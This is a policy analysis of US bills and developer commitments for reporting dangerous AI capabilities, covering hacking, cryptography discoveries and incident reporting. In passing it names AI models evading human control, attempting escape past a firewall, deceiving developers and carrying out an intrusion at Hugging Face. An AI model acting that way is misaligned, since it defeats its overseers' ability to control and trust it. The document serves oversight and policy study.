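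The hacking and weapons triggers apply only if the ability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The AI research trigger applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious. The other triggers are attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of its weights, some near-misses, and anything else the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

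A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these triggers has been met, and less time if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The report would describe the ability, when the developer discovered it, and what it might mean for security. The developer would send further reports as it learned more. The Secretary could share the information with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Congressional leaders would hear about an imminent or ongoing risk within 48 hours, and about everything else within 30 days.

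Under this bill, Northmere would have to report Heron-3's hacking ability by May 7, 87 days before the release. The three state laws require nothing until June 30, and then only a summary. The bill's maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so Northmere could owe $174 million if it reported nothing until the release.

The trigger for evading control excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, provided that the model is not in production use and the result does not indicate how it would behave in production. The hacking and weapons triggers have no exception for test results, so a successful hacking test would be reportable even if the model had only done what its testers asked.

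The wording has some weaknesses, though:

- **Which models it covers.** Commerce would have 180 days to designate models using "capability or other thresholds". If it listed models by name, a new one might not be on the list when its developer discovered the ability. If it defined a class of models by what they can do, a model would be covered as soon as it reached the threshold.
- **AI research.** The word "unprompted" could exclude the most likely case. Researchers normally ask a model to write code or run an experiment, so a model could automate much of a company's research without ever doing so unprompted.
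- **Near-misses.** A near-miss counts only if luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. If the company's own firewall stops a model from escaping, that is a near-miss under the federal guidance of October 2026, but probably not under this provision. The attempt itself might still be reportable as an effort to evade control.
- **Repeated reports.** Many frontier models could already meet the hacking trigger. A report on each new one would tell officials little unless it included a comparison with earlier models, which the bill does not explicitly require.

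The bill also does not require companies to run tests or to forecast the abilities of planned models.

It puts unusually strong limits on how officials may use reports. The reports would be exempt from public records requests. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety or to enforce the reporting duty itself, and a court could still hold the company liable based on evidence from elsewhere.

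These provisions come close to allowing officials to delay a release without punishing the company for reporting honestly. But a delay could count both as regulating the company and as preventing a risk. The bill also doesn't give Commerce a separate power to block a release, so officials would need authority from another law.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much broader. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. The representatives behind it include Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill to July 23.

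The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as California's law, but defines two of them more broadly. It includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The other two, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, are essentially unchanged.

A developer would have 72 hours to report one of these incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days.

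According to the same analysis, three of the federal bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, compared with one in California. Developers could therefore have to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face within three days under the federal bill. But a model's ability alone does not trigger a report, so developers would not have to report success in a hacking test.

Information about capabilities would reach the government more slowly. Large developers, meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule if the Under Secretary agreed. The bill would also set up a confidential channel through which they could report on catastrophic risk at any time. A company could use it to report a capability the day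 after a test, but would not have to.

The strongest early-warning provision applies to auditors rather than developers. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to continuously assess whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk enough. If "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes" led the organisation to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

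A new ability could therefore trigger a report within a week from someone other than the model's developer. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the earlier draft left developers to report a potential hazard found by an auditor. Direct reporting by the auditor is better because the company cannot delay or soften the message.

But the auditor first has to learn about the ability. The developer must give the auditor access to records and staff on request, but does not have to volunteer each new test result. The seven days begin only when the auditor reaches its conclusion. The provision would also take a long time to start, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor.

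Another provision of the FRONTIER Act would remove an obstacle that California's law seems to create for companies that want to give software makers early access to a model. A company could delay its public report if it shared the model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time it shared the model. Officials and defenders would then learn about the ability before the public did.

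| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Does discovering an ability trigger a report? | Yes, for hacking and weapons; for AI research, only if the model shows the ability unprompted | Not from the developer; an auditor must report if the ability overturns its earlier finding |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours for incidents; 7 days for an auditor's new finding; 3 months for summaries |
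| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day for each violation by a developer |

### From a report to an order

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

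These orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. They would replace improvised decisions like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models. A company that received an order could demand a hearing and see the evidence against it.

Officials might not be able to use the power when they receive an early warning. A model that can write exploits but runs only on a disconnected network may not pose an imminent risk, even if its developer plans to release it in three months. Officials could use the warning to prepare, but would probably have to wait until the release was near to issue an order.

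### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on their own draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

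By early December, attention had moved to three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act would let states go further than Congress, which is a major change from the July version. That version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It could have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing much of what they require, and would also have prevented New York from adding a deadline for reporting new abilities. However, Transformer notes that the revision sets no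 binding federal safety standards.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could hardly approve a model without learning what it can do, but when they learned it would depend on the company's release plans, not on when an ability was discovered. The approval requirement would not by itself make a company disclose an ability in a model it intended to keep for internal use.

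Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Companies report incidents after they happen, but Transformer reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator watching a test could learn of an ability the same day, without waiting for a report. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

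Congress had passed none of these bills by December 4, 2026. Moran and Schiff had introduced theirs, and the FRONTIER Act was under revision. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with Maloy as its only Republican backer.

### The case for a federal duty

The bills' supporters argue that the government cannot prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network calls for "a reliable window into powerful AI models developing dangerous capabilities". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants "mechanisms to identify these risks early". Merken and Scarcella quote Moran calling the act a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

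They also doubt that companies will volunteer enough information. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Jacobs. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute likewise told Senate leaders on September 16 that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). It accused companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they had lost control of unreleased models.

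Supporters of a reporting law can also point to the history of Executive Order 14110. President Biden created the reporting duty without Congress, and President Trump ended it on his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule. A voluntary agreement can end just as easily. A law would last longer, which matters for a system that depends on comparing each new model with earlier ones.

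Some supporters think even compulsory reports would not be enough, because the company decides what to test and how to describe the results. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, proposed "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" to evaluate and report risks. He argued that a law should require this of every company, including those that had not volunteered.

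### The case against it

Opponents object to the burden of reporting. The White House made this argument against Biden's order in 2025, and an industry critic in the Washington Examiner attacked the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The objection is much stronger for audits than for short notices. BIS estimated in 2024 that its quarterly rule would affect no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. A licensed auditor with continuous access to staff and records would cost far more and create more opportunities for leaks.

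Obernolte is concerned about conflicting rules. He wants federal oversight that keeps pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and the summary of his bill warns against a patchwork of state regulations. This is an argument for a single federal rule rather than no rule. Companies could also meet most of the existing state duties with one well-written report, because the three laws are so similar.

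A more serious objection is that nobody has agreed on how to measure the abilities companies would have to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". Moran's bill has a similar problem, because two companies could honestly disagree about when a model "materially" helps an attacker.

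But a company can report a clear result without an agreed method. Northmere could state how many test systems Heron-3 broke into and let officials judge what that means. The lack of agreed methods is a better argument against automatic penalties or bans based on a single score than against reporting.

Finally, the reports might go to an office that cannot use them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary would receive incident reports, write rules and license auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on LessWrong, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the earlier draft. The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover a model with dangerous abilities that was trained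 with less compute than the threshold.

The introduced text supports the concern about resources. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Moran's bill sets aside no money, even though Commerce might receive a report on every new frontier model.

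## What have developers promised to tell governments, and what have they told them?

Developers have made few promises to notify governments of dangerous abilities, but in 2026 they told governments more than they had promised. In late 2025, researchers comparing five leading Western developers found a firm commitment to notify the government only in Anthropic's safety framework. Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information, and they found no commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. In 2026, Anthropic briefed US officials on Claude Mythos Preview before its launch. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet before the public heard of them.

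### The first pledges

In July 2023, leading US developers agreed with the White House to work towards sharing information about risks, including dangerous or emergent capabilities, with one another and with governments. They set no deadlines and did not define a dangerous capability.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes one attempt to put the pledge into practice. Anthropic was trying out a "responsible disclosure process" with other AI companies, based on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The companies would tell each other about significant risks they found and ways to reduce them. Anthropic promised to tell governments what it learned about running such a process, but did not promise to share each finding.

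At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, more detail than they could publish, "as appropriate", which left each company to decide what to share and when.

### "Will notify" and "aim to share"

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for commitments to notify a government when a model crosses a red line.

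| Developer | When it would tell a government | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model needs stronger protections than the company's "ASL-2" standard | "will notify" |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" | "aim to share" |
| OpenAI | No commitment found | |
| Meta | No commitment found | |
| xAI | No commitment found | |

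Anthropic's promise to notify officials was firm but covered very little. It applied to models that needed more than AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the company's ordinary set of protections against misuse and theft. From such a notice, officials would have learned that Anthropic considered a model more dangerous than earlier ones, but not necessarily what it could do. Anthropic first applied the stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so officials would have learned little from later notices that another model also needed more than ASL-2.

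Google's wording allows more exceptions. Google only aims to share information, and only if the model has reached a threshold, the risk is material and unmitigated, and sharing would help make frontier AI safer. The most important condition is that the risk be unmitigated. The developer of the fictional Heron-3 had disconnected its test network and limited access to 35 employees, so it could reasonably argue that it had mitigated the risk and tell nobody. Defenders would then get no warning in the weeks when the developer still had the model under control, which is when a warning is most useful to them.

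The other three companies, whose rows are blank, may still have briefed officials, since a company can do so without having promised to. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. California's law now requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, whatever their frameworks contain.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is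 safe, instead of assigning it a safety level, so a promise that depends on ASL-2 fits the new framework poorly.

Anthropic's new policy makes one specific promise to policymakers. If a model could replace the few experts able to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic harm, Anthropic would identify the most worrying ways someone could use it, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this work with policymakers. This is better than a bare notice in one respect, because officials would learn what to do. But the promise has no deadline and does not cover the test results that showed the danger.

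The policy also introduces Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes with some redactions. They explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to each other. Officials can read these public reports, but a confidential report could include details that are unsafe to publish.

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if a normal year of progress multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81, as much as two normal years. Anthropic concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be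 sensible.

None of these thresholds concerns hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous, so a promise to report every threshold crossed would not have covered it.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote "will notify" and then did not notify would be easier to penalise than one that wrote "aim to share", so the law gives companies a reason to use weaker wording.

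Companies can also keep their voluntary policies separate from the frameworks they use to comply with the law. Anthropic's policy says the company does this for laws such as SB 53. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might therefore be harder to enforce.

### How outsiders rated the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, rated the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and a written explanation for each score.

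| | Median framework | A framework combining the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18% | 54% |
| Risk governance, including transparency | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The gap between the two columns is widest for governance, the area that includes transparency. Companies could close much of that gap by copying one another, without new science.

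The ratings are a limited guide to whether a government will hear about a dangerous ability. Each rating covers a whole framework, so a company could score fairly well without promising to notify anyone. The ratings also measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not whether the company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison addresses notification more directly, but it lists commitments without scoring them.

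Two of SaferAI's findings are relevant to notifying governments. Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have broken a promise. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. If a company reports only when a model crosses a listed threshold, the government may never learn about an unexpected ability.

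### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, announced in 2025, covers capabilities more explicitly than the frameworks do, but its signatories promise to tell one another, not governments. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement defines "capabilities of concern" as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, and it is limited to national security and public safety.

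This arrangement is useful because a rival's engineers can immediately understand a technical warning and test their own model for the same ability. But a company could comply with the agreement without ever telling a government official anything. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement, so the public cannot tell whether any company has used it to report a capability. The institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

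### Case 1: OpenAI's public warnings

OpenAI gave two clear forecasts of dangerous abilities in 2025, both public. On June 18, it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI did not name the model or give a date, but it invited government researchers and non-governmental organisations to a biodefence summit in July.

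OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 29 days after the warning, and treated it as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The second warning, on December 10, concerned hacking. OpenAI wrote that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It defined that level as the ability to write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. This time it published scores on capture-the-flag challenges, where GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. On February 5, 2026, 57 days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

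In both cases, OpenAI later applied the label it had forecast. But the company made the forecasts, ran the tests and chose the label itself, so these cases are weak evidence of how well developers can predict a model's abilities.

The warnings were also less useful to a government than a confidential report would have been, because they left out which model was coming, when OpenAI would release it, and what the company wanted officials to do. But publishing them carried little risk, since they contained no method that an attacker could copy and the trend in hacking scores was already visible. A company can sensibly publish a forecast and send the government the details privately.

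According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 1, nine months after the second warning, that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, the company's highest level. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly soon, but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 requires safeguards for a model at this level even during development. The danger therefore begins before release, and developers should privately notify the government then too, because an announcement shortly before release leaves defenders little time.

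Other public warnings in 2026 were much more general. In June, intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote in a joint statement on attacks using frontier AI: "The timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Such statements may persuade a hospital's directors to spend more on security, but they can't replace a capability report, because defenders can't learn from them which systems a particular model can break into.

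### Case 2: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic told officials about Mythos Preview before announcing it to the public on April 7, 2026. Its staff had begun using an early version on February 24, and tests over the next six weeks revealed the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic says it briefed senior US officials before the launch. The value of that briefing depends heavily on when it happened. A briefing on March 10, two weeks into internal use, would have given officials 28 days before the announcement, while one on April 6 would have given them one day, probably too little to find the right people. Government organisations were also among the outside testers, who can learn more about a model than officials can from a briefing.

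Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By the time of the announcement, some officials had heard about the model, some testers had used it, and some software makers were about to start using it to fix their products. No law or published threshold had required Anthropic to follow this order.

The company also chose which defenders got access. Four employees of Comcast, a US communications company, criticise this practice in a paper published by Aspen Digital. They accept that developers mean well, but argue that a private company should not decide alone who receives such a powerful tool. Their objections are that:

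- no company knows all the software used in power grids, telephone networks and banks, so whole sectors may go without protection
- organisations left out cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or personal connections, and those chosen gain an advantage over competitors
- releasing abilities faster than defenders can absorb them adds to the cost and the danger

They propose public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. The details of the model and the flaws it finds would stay secret.

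Comcast would benefit from wider access, so its employees are not neutral, but their point about coverage is a good one. About 50 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, and CISA recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so even an equal division would have given each sector only about three. Actual coverage is wider than that, because a software maker's fix protects its customers in every sector. But specialised industrial equipment may depend on a manufacturer that no AI company has thought of. A government coordinator could point out such gaps if the developer consulted it before choosing the participants.

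The government was less orderly in its later response to Anthropic's models, and improvised a decision to make the company withdraw two of them for 18 days. Officials had been told about one model early, but that did not ensure that they knew what to do about the next ones.

Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities turned out to extend beyond hacking software to breaking cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 28, describes two advances that researchers made using the model. They significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new way to attack a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The simplified form scrambles data fewer times than the real cipher does. Cryptographers study such versions to learn how large the real cipher's margin of safety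 is.

Neither result affected any system in use. But the post amounted to a public capability report, because it showed that a frontier model could help find new weaknesses in serious cryptography. It appeared four months before officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography people rely on every day.

### Case 3: The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

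The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw, which a programmer can correct with an update, because organisations have to replace the affected method with one based on different mathematics. The replacements are post-quantum standards, which the US government adopted to resist future quantum computers. The companies say these standards do not share the weaknesses.

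The public heard about the discoveries in stages, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, recount.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards |
| December 2 | The NSA urges faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies |
| December 2 | Three US government bodies state that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
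| December 2 | Eight technology companies back the call to upgrade |
| December 3 | The UK's cybersecurity agency confirms that there is a new discovery |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries |

### Two findings that people confused

The attack that Anthropic published on November 30 targets ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards, and would need a quantum computer that does not yet exist. It is unrelated to the weaknesses the companies reported privately, which concern methods in use today.

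The difference matters because the post-quantum standards are the remedy for the second problem. Anyone who confused the two problems could conclude that the new standards were unsafe and delay the upgrade the NSA was urging. This mistake was easy to make. On December 2, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's published research, the only detailed finding then available. It also quoted Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

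The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up part of the confusion the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms, which were currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He added that about 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

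Whitehouse also revealed that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner, through classified channels. He referred questions about the finders' identity to the NSA. Passing the warning through the US government protects the secret, but a country without a close relationship with the US may hear nothing, even if its banks and hospitals use the same encryption.

### What the companies withheld

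The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods, or give the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the discoveries merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. Without these details, people speculated online, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were "not being drained."

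Some people knew more than the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two common methods, was affected. He may only have been cautious, but readers could easily take his advice as a hint about what he had heard. Officials who brief several companies also need to agree on what those companies will say in public.

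Keeping the methods secret was still reasonable. People fixing a software flaw need to know where it is, but here the remedy is much the same whichever current algorithm is weak, so publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders. Without revealing anything about the discovery, the NSA could tell organisations to list the algorithms they use, identify equipment they cannot update and move to newer security settings.

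But the secrecy did make it harder to decide what to replace first. If only one common method is weak, an organisation that uses several would want to start with that one. An organisation that doesn't know which one is weak has to treat them all as equally urgent, and a small water utility may not have the resources to do that, even if a large company does.

The case for hiding the dates is weaker. Outsiders need them to check whether the companies reported "promptly", though publishing the dates might help rivals work out how quickly the companies' models are improving. Each company could publish the number of days between its discovery and its report to the government without revealing either date.

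### Why early warning matters more for encryption

According to the NSA advisory that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An upgrade cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. Cryptographers often express the problem with an inequality that the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed:

x + y > z

Here *x* is how many years information must stay secret, *y* is how many years it will take an organisation to replace its encryption, and *z* is how many years it will be until someone can break the old encryption. If *x + y* is greater than *z*, some of the organisation's messages will become readable while they still need to be secret.

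Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for five years. If it finishes upgrading at the end of 2030, the UK's target for the highest-priority systems, *y* is about four years. An attack that became practical any time in the next nine years would expose some of its records. If the hospital finished in mid-2027, the deadline Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their own systems, that period would shrink to about five and a half years.

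If a report arrives three months earlier, the organisation can finish at most three months earlier, which protects the messages it sends during those months but not the ones it sent before. Early warning of a software flaw can sometimes prevent all harm, because defenders fix the flaw before anyone else finds it. With encryption, every day of delay can add messages that nobody can protect later.

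The warnings had practical effects. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in the US, the UK and Australia urged others to move faster, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other large companies. The UK kept its timetable, though Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines were not optional. The US had moved its federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year, so the discoveries added urgency to a change that was already under way.

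### Reporting a discovery and reporting an ability

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about specific weaknesses. They were reporting discoveries, as someone might report a flaw to a software maker, rather than reporting what the models can do.

In a joint statement published by the NSA, the three US government bodies discussed what frontier models could do separately from the discoveries that companies had disclosed. They first wrote that the models could solve some of the most complex unsolved problems in mathematics, and that this had "real implications" for cryptography. They mentioned the discoveries only later. The officials clearly understood that an ability lay behind the discoveries, but they described it only in very general terms.

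A useful report on the ability would answer questions such as these:

- How many cryptographic methods did the company ask the model to attack, and how many did it weaken?
- How much help did human experts give?
- How long did the work take, and what did it cost?
- Could the company's earlier models do the same?
- Would the model's safeguards stop an outsider from using it in this way?

The answers would change what a government should do. The same discovery could come from a model that weakened one of 50 methods after months of guidance from leading cryptographers, or from one that weakened ten of them in a weekend without help. Few attackers could repeat the first result. In the second case, officials would have to assume that others would soon find the same weaknesses and more.

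The companies have said publicly that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. They have tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which supports that warning because a third may soon do the same.

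The difference between reporting discoveries and reporting abilities will also matter after the upgrade to post-quantum standards, because people can use models to look for weaknesses in those too. Anthropic's published attack on the new standards is not practical, but it shows that people are already using models this way. A government that asked only for discoveries would learn about each weakness after a model had found it. If it also tracked how this ability changes from one model to the next, it could decide in advance which standards need a backup.

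None of the existing laws described earlier would have required a prompt report of either kind, because the weaknesses were not an incident and did not come from a new release. Moran's bill in Congress might have covered the ability, since a model that can weaken widely used encryption could help with attacks on important infrastructure. If so, the developer would have had seven days to report it.

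Documents that companies publish at release are also becoming a less dependable source. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause should keep dangerous abilities away from the public for longer. But if Anthropic keeps a model entirely to itself, the EU's full Model Report and California's public report will never be due, and officials will depend on periodic summaries and what the company chooses to tell them.

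## Why might a developer stay silent, and what would change that?

A developer that reports a dangerous ability bears most of the disadvantages, while other people get most of the benefits. If the warning leads a software maker to fix a flaw in time, the hospitals that use the software are safer, but none of them pays the AI company. The report may also give competitors a hint, future plaintiffs useful evidence, and officials a reason to delay the company's next release.

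### What a report can cost the company

The more people read a report, the more likely it is to leak, and companies worry about trade secrets as well as attackers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. The treaty bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying that countries comply.

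A report might also help rivals catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A confidential report to a government could include much more. But even a bare statement that a method works may persuade a competitor to try it.

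People disagree about whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a database of AI incidents could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which proposed the database, argued that reporting would reduce the risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements could show that it had acted reasonably. Both could be right, since the same record helps a company that acted on what it found and hurts one that did nothing.

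Regulators may also respond to a report by investigating the company that sent it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required this. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It could hardly have ignored an incomplete account of a serious event, but other companies may conclude that they should report only what the law clearly requires.

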